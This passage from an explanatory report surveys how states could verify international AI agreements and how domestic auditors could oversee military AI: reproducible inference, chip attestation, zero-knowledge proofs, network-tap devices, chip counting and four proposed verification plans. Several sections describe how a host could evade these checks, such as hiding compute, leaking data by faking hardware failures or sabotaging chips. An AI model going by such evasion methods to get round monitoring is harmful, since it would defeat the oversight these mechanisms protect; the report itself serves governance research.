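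Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this slack is mostly avoidable. In his tests on unmodified software, language models gave results identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software and a few other settings stayed the same. Of these settings, only the number of requests in each batch changes from moment to moment, and the host can log it as a single number. He also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces exactly what several types of Nvidia chip compute when they run a small language model, so inspectors would not need the same chips. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

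These results cover models that are answering requests. Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on all the earlier ones, and Cankaya suggests auditing finished models first. Other researchers avoid rounding altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes whole-number calculations that give the same result on different machines, though the experiments involved only honest machines. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original work, so all these designs rely on samples.

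### Attestation

Some chips can produce evidence of which software they loaded, a process called attestation. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip. When the chip starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads and signs the combined result with that key. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with that of a program the inspector has already read. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the chip loaded that exact version of the program. Confidential computing combines attestation with encrypted memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read the data inside.

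Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the most mature of the techniques. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to promise customers private AI, and that Nvidia has built them into its data center chips since the H100. Harack thinks they are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but would not rely on them against an American or Chinese effort to steal state secrets.

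Three weaknesses explain the caution. First, whoever controls the manufacturer's keys could sign a statement for software that never ran, so a Chinese inspector would have to trust Nvidia and an American inspector would have to trust Huawei. Second, the host has the chips in its own building and can attack them physically, which commercial designers mostly did not plan for. Third, the hash covers only what the designers included. When the security firm Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system, it found that settings outside the hash were an important source of vulnerabilities.

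The fourth weakness matters most for a treaty. Attestation covers one program, but the same machine may be running another beside it. Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of its capacity goes undetected, the hidden work reaches 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling on training runs in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than four months.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

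A zero-knowledge proof lets the host convince the inspectors that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be "we hold a model with this approved hash, and it produced the output we sealed on Tuesday". The host would not have to bring its model to a shared facility.

Many such proofs rely on the fact that two different curves of a certain kind can cross at only a limited number of points. The host writes its calculation as a long list of small steps and encodes the list as one curve, so that any false step produces a different curve. It seals the curve with a hash. The inspectors then pick a random point and ask for the curve's value there. Two different curves might cross at up to a million points, but if the inspectors choose among 10¹⁸ possible points, a false curve passes with a probability of at most one in a trillion. The host also mixes random numbers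 into the curve beforehand, so the value at that point reveals nothing about the model. Real systems are more elaborate, but they also test a whole calculation at a few unpredictable places.

The obstacle is computing time. In the best-known experiment, which Cankaya's system overview discusses, one graphics chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens, or about 108 proofs a day. That is still fast enough to check a sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips set aside for proofs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If no proof failed, one could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. Each proof would take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, if the trend in the experiment continues.

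Proof systems also calculate in whole numbers, while AI chips round their results. A proof that reproduced the chip's rounding would take much more work, and how to build one efficiently is still an open problem.

### Watching the wires and the power supply

Inspectors can also monitor everything that enters and leaves the building. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the point where a data center connects to the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes. Two fused glass fibers split the light in the cable, so the host receives a copy of whatever the device sends and can confirm that it contains only hashes. A cheater could hide data in the unused parts of each message, so the device overwrites them with random numbers. Each side supplies half of the randomness and commits to it before seeing the other's half, so neither can control the result.

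The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. So far they have simulated it in software at 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built separate parts that run at full speed, so that speed looks achievable, but nobody has tested the whole device in hardware.

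Such a device makes it hard to get the result of a secret calculation out of the building, but it does not prevent the calculation itself. The researchers estimate that a cheater could still leak about a thousand bits a day by faking hardware failures. Most useful results are far larger than that, but the researchers see a remaining risk from secret calculations with very short answers. A thousand bits is enough for a dozen sets of map coordinates, for example, so a secret program that chose targets could still send out its results. To catch such calculations, inspectors would need other checks on what the chips are doing.

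Power meters give rougher evidence. Gloria Z expects training and ordinary use to leave different patterns in electricity use and network traffic, which could expose a false declaration. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could classify work by power use alone if a state were trying to deceive them. They prefer a physical limit, under which a group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but an outside connection too slow for a large training run. The outside connection would still be fast enough to answer users' requests, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

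### How counting chips limits cheating

Large training runs need so many chips for so long that a rough count of its chips limits what a host can hide. If a host uses 25,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 1.25 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

If the host can hide only 1,000 chips, the same run takes more than six years. The figures are similar for hidden time on declared chips. If a country declares 500,000 chips and inspectors can account for 99% of their working time, the unexplained time is equivalent to 5,000 chips running full-time, and the run would take 463 days. If inspectors can account for 99.9%, it would take nearly 13 years.

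Inspectors should assume that the real periods could be shorter. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for an H100, every period halves. Better algorithms shorten them further by letting a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so an agreement would have to lower its ceiling as algorithms improve. For chips whose use inspectors cannot verify at all, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the host to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

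### Four plans for putting the pieces together

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organizes the techniques into six layers. The first three depend on machines and the other three on people.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log and sign what they run | Rivals distrust each other's chip suppliers, and old chips may need replacing |
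| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Declared work must add up to what the chips could have done | Inspectors also need trusted computers for re-running samples |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
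| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

In principle, any one layer could verify an agreement by itself once that layer is complete, and using several would guard against a flaw in one. A complete layer must establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centers did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centers. A cheater will exploit whichever of these the inspectors check worst.

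Harack and colleagues focus on two technical approaches, both of which end in the neutral data center. One uses the confidential computing already built into leading chips, and the other uses new network hardware that hashes all traffic. They recommend exploring both because a flaw in the chips would not also disable the network devices.

Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI starts with what states want to know, such as where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether the model in use is the one an evaluator tested. Its most useful argument is that access can replace technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data center and count chips need no new hardware, but the host has to let them in.

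In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This "guarantee processor" could record what the chip does and block forbidden work. Two blocs that distrust each other could each build their own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same output. As an illustration, they suggest this duplication might raise the cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Cankaya's system overview sets a lower cost target, under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally under 1%.

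| Report | What states could start with | What needs more time |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | The three technical layers, which a cheater could probably evade until research advances |
| Harack and colleagues | Confidential computing on the newest chips | Devices outside the chip, perhaps several months; new features inside chips, several years |
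| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips on site | Most mechanisms, years; one add-on device, under two years to design and test |
| Aarne and Petrie | An interim standard based on existing security hardware | A design that rival states both trust |

The estimate of several months for off-chip devices looks optimistic. Harack and colleagues published it in July 2025, assuming a focused effort, and in June 2026 the network device described above existed only as a design and a simulation. The estimate may still be right, because nobody had made that effort, but it shows what engineers could do with money and political backing rather than what is likely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews treaty proposals and finds that they all depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard, including meters on chips and proofs that a training run obeyed the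 rules.

The four reports agree that verification is feasible with a few years of work, but they are not independent. Aaron Scher, Onni Aarne and Miles Brundage contributed to Harack's report, and each also helped write one of the other three.

### Where the techniques stop

All of these checks begin with a host's declaration, which can leave out a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the permitted size of a training run shrinks. They start from figures by the research group Epoch AI, which looked for large sites and located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies, about 1.1 million to China, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

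Satellites can reliably find a data center that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips. At the speed in the worked example, a site just below that size could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months. New chips are easier to control, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones and inspectors could follow them from the factory. The main danger is chips that companies sold before any agreement began.

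Compromised hardware is a problem even in declared data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand guarantee processors. If a saboteur slips in 1,000 bad devices, inspectors have a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a thief who wants to copy a model may need only one bad device, which inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding. Researchers have also shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemistry of its silicon but not its visible layout, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. This is the main reason for duplicating the machines and comparing their results.

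Small models escape verification for a different reason. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their verification layers to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. The army's image model is one such model. Even a training run of 10²² operations would occupy 100 chips for only a little over two days, and it would go undetected under any agreement of this kind.

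Rules about use are also harder to verify than rules about training. Training happens in a building with a power supply and a few cables, while the army's drone carries its own processor over a battlefield, where an enemy may jam it or shoot it down. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can verify rules for data centers today, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. The same effort would improve the prospects for verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons only from "very limited" to "limited".

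Software like Maven, which runs in data centers and on soldiers' screens, falls in between. Inspectors could in principle confirm which language model answered an officer's question and that nobody had altered the answer. They could not tell from this whether the officer had checked the target.

### What a domestic overseer could use

Scher and Thiergart note that many of these mechanisms would also work for regulation within one country. The security problem is easier there because an auditor does not normally have to assume that the defense ministry has sabotaged its own chips, and officials who falsify records can go to prison. Weaker tools may therefore be enough for an overseer who is not allowed to see a classified system, such as a civilian regulator or a parliamentary committee without clearances.

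Hashes are the cheapest tool and need no new hardware. When the lawyers approve the drone, the ministry could give the national auditor a hash of the approved software. If the drone's control computer supported attestation, it could sign a statement before each launch that included the hash of the software on board. By comparing the two hashes, the auditor would learn whether soldiers were using unreviewed software, but not what the software does. The auditor would also learn how often the ministry changed versions, which is a minor disclosure.

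The ministry could also deposit a daily hash of its targeting records. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could check whether anyone had edited the target entry or deleted a warning afterwards. As with the sealed attack records, the entry could still have been wrong from the start.

Confidential computing could let an overseer check facts about records they are not allowed to read. Suppose the lawyers approved the drone only for clear weather. The auditor and the ministry could agree on a program that reads the attack logs and reports whether more than 5% of attacks took place in other conditions. The auditor would inspect the program and check the attestation, and the logs would stay secret. Gloria Z suggests that an outside auditor could verify this way that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance. The ministry would have to accept that even a yes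 or no reveals something, and the auditor would have to trust that the weather entries in the logs are accurate.

A similar arrangement could help the military check its suppliers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol in which an AI company hashes its training in blocks and a customer re-runs chosen blocks inside a confidential computing environment. The Air Force, which complained to congressional auditors that companies' models were opaque, could use something like it to confirm how a model was trained. Harack adds that developers, who now usually let outside auditors only question a model, could let them examine its weights and training data in this way.

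Zero-knowledge proofs would at least partly help the engineer on the watchlist. An intelligence agency could prove to a judge, without revealing the model, that her score of 0.93 came from the same approved model that scored everyone else, run on records the agency had sealed before she sued. But the proof would not show that the records were accurate or why they produced a high score, which are the points she wants to dispute.

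These tools can check only what somebody has thought to ask about. By sending out surveys and questioning officials, GAO staff learned that some Pentagon projects had identified no operational risks. A program that counted attacks in fog would never have revealed that. An overseer who can read the files is therefore still better at finding the unexpected, and the tools are most useful where the law or the agency keeps such a person out.

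They also depend on a legal duty, because an agency has little reason to volunteer evidence that could later contradict it. A law that made armed forces keep records of how their systems select targets, as the Senate committee proposed, could also require them to deposit a daily hash of those records with an auditor, at almost no extra cost.
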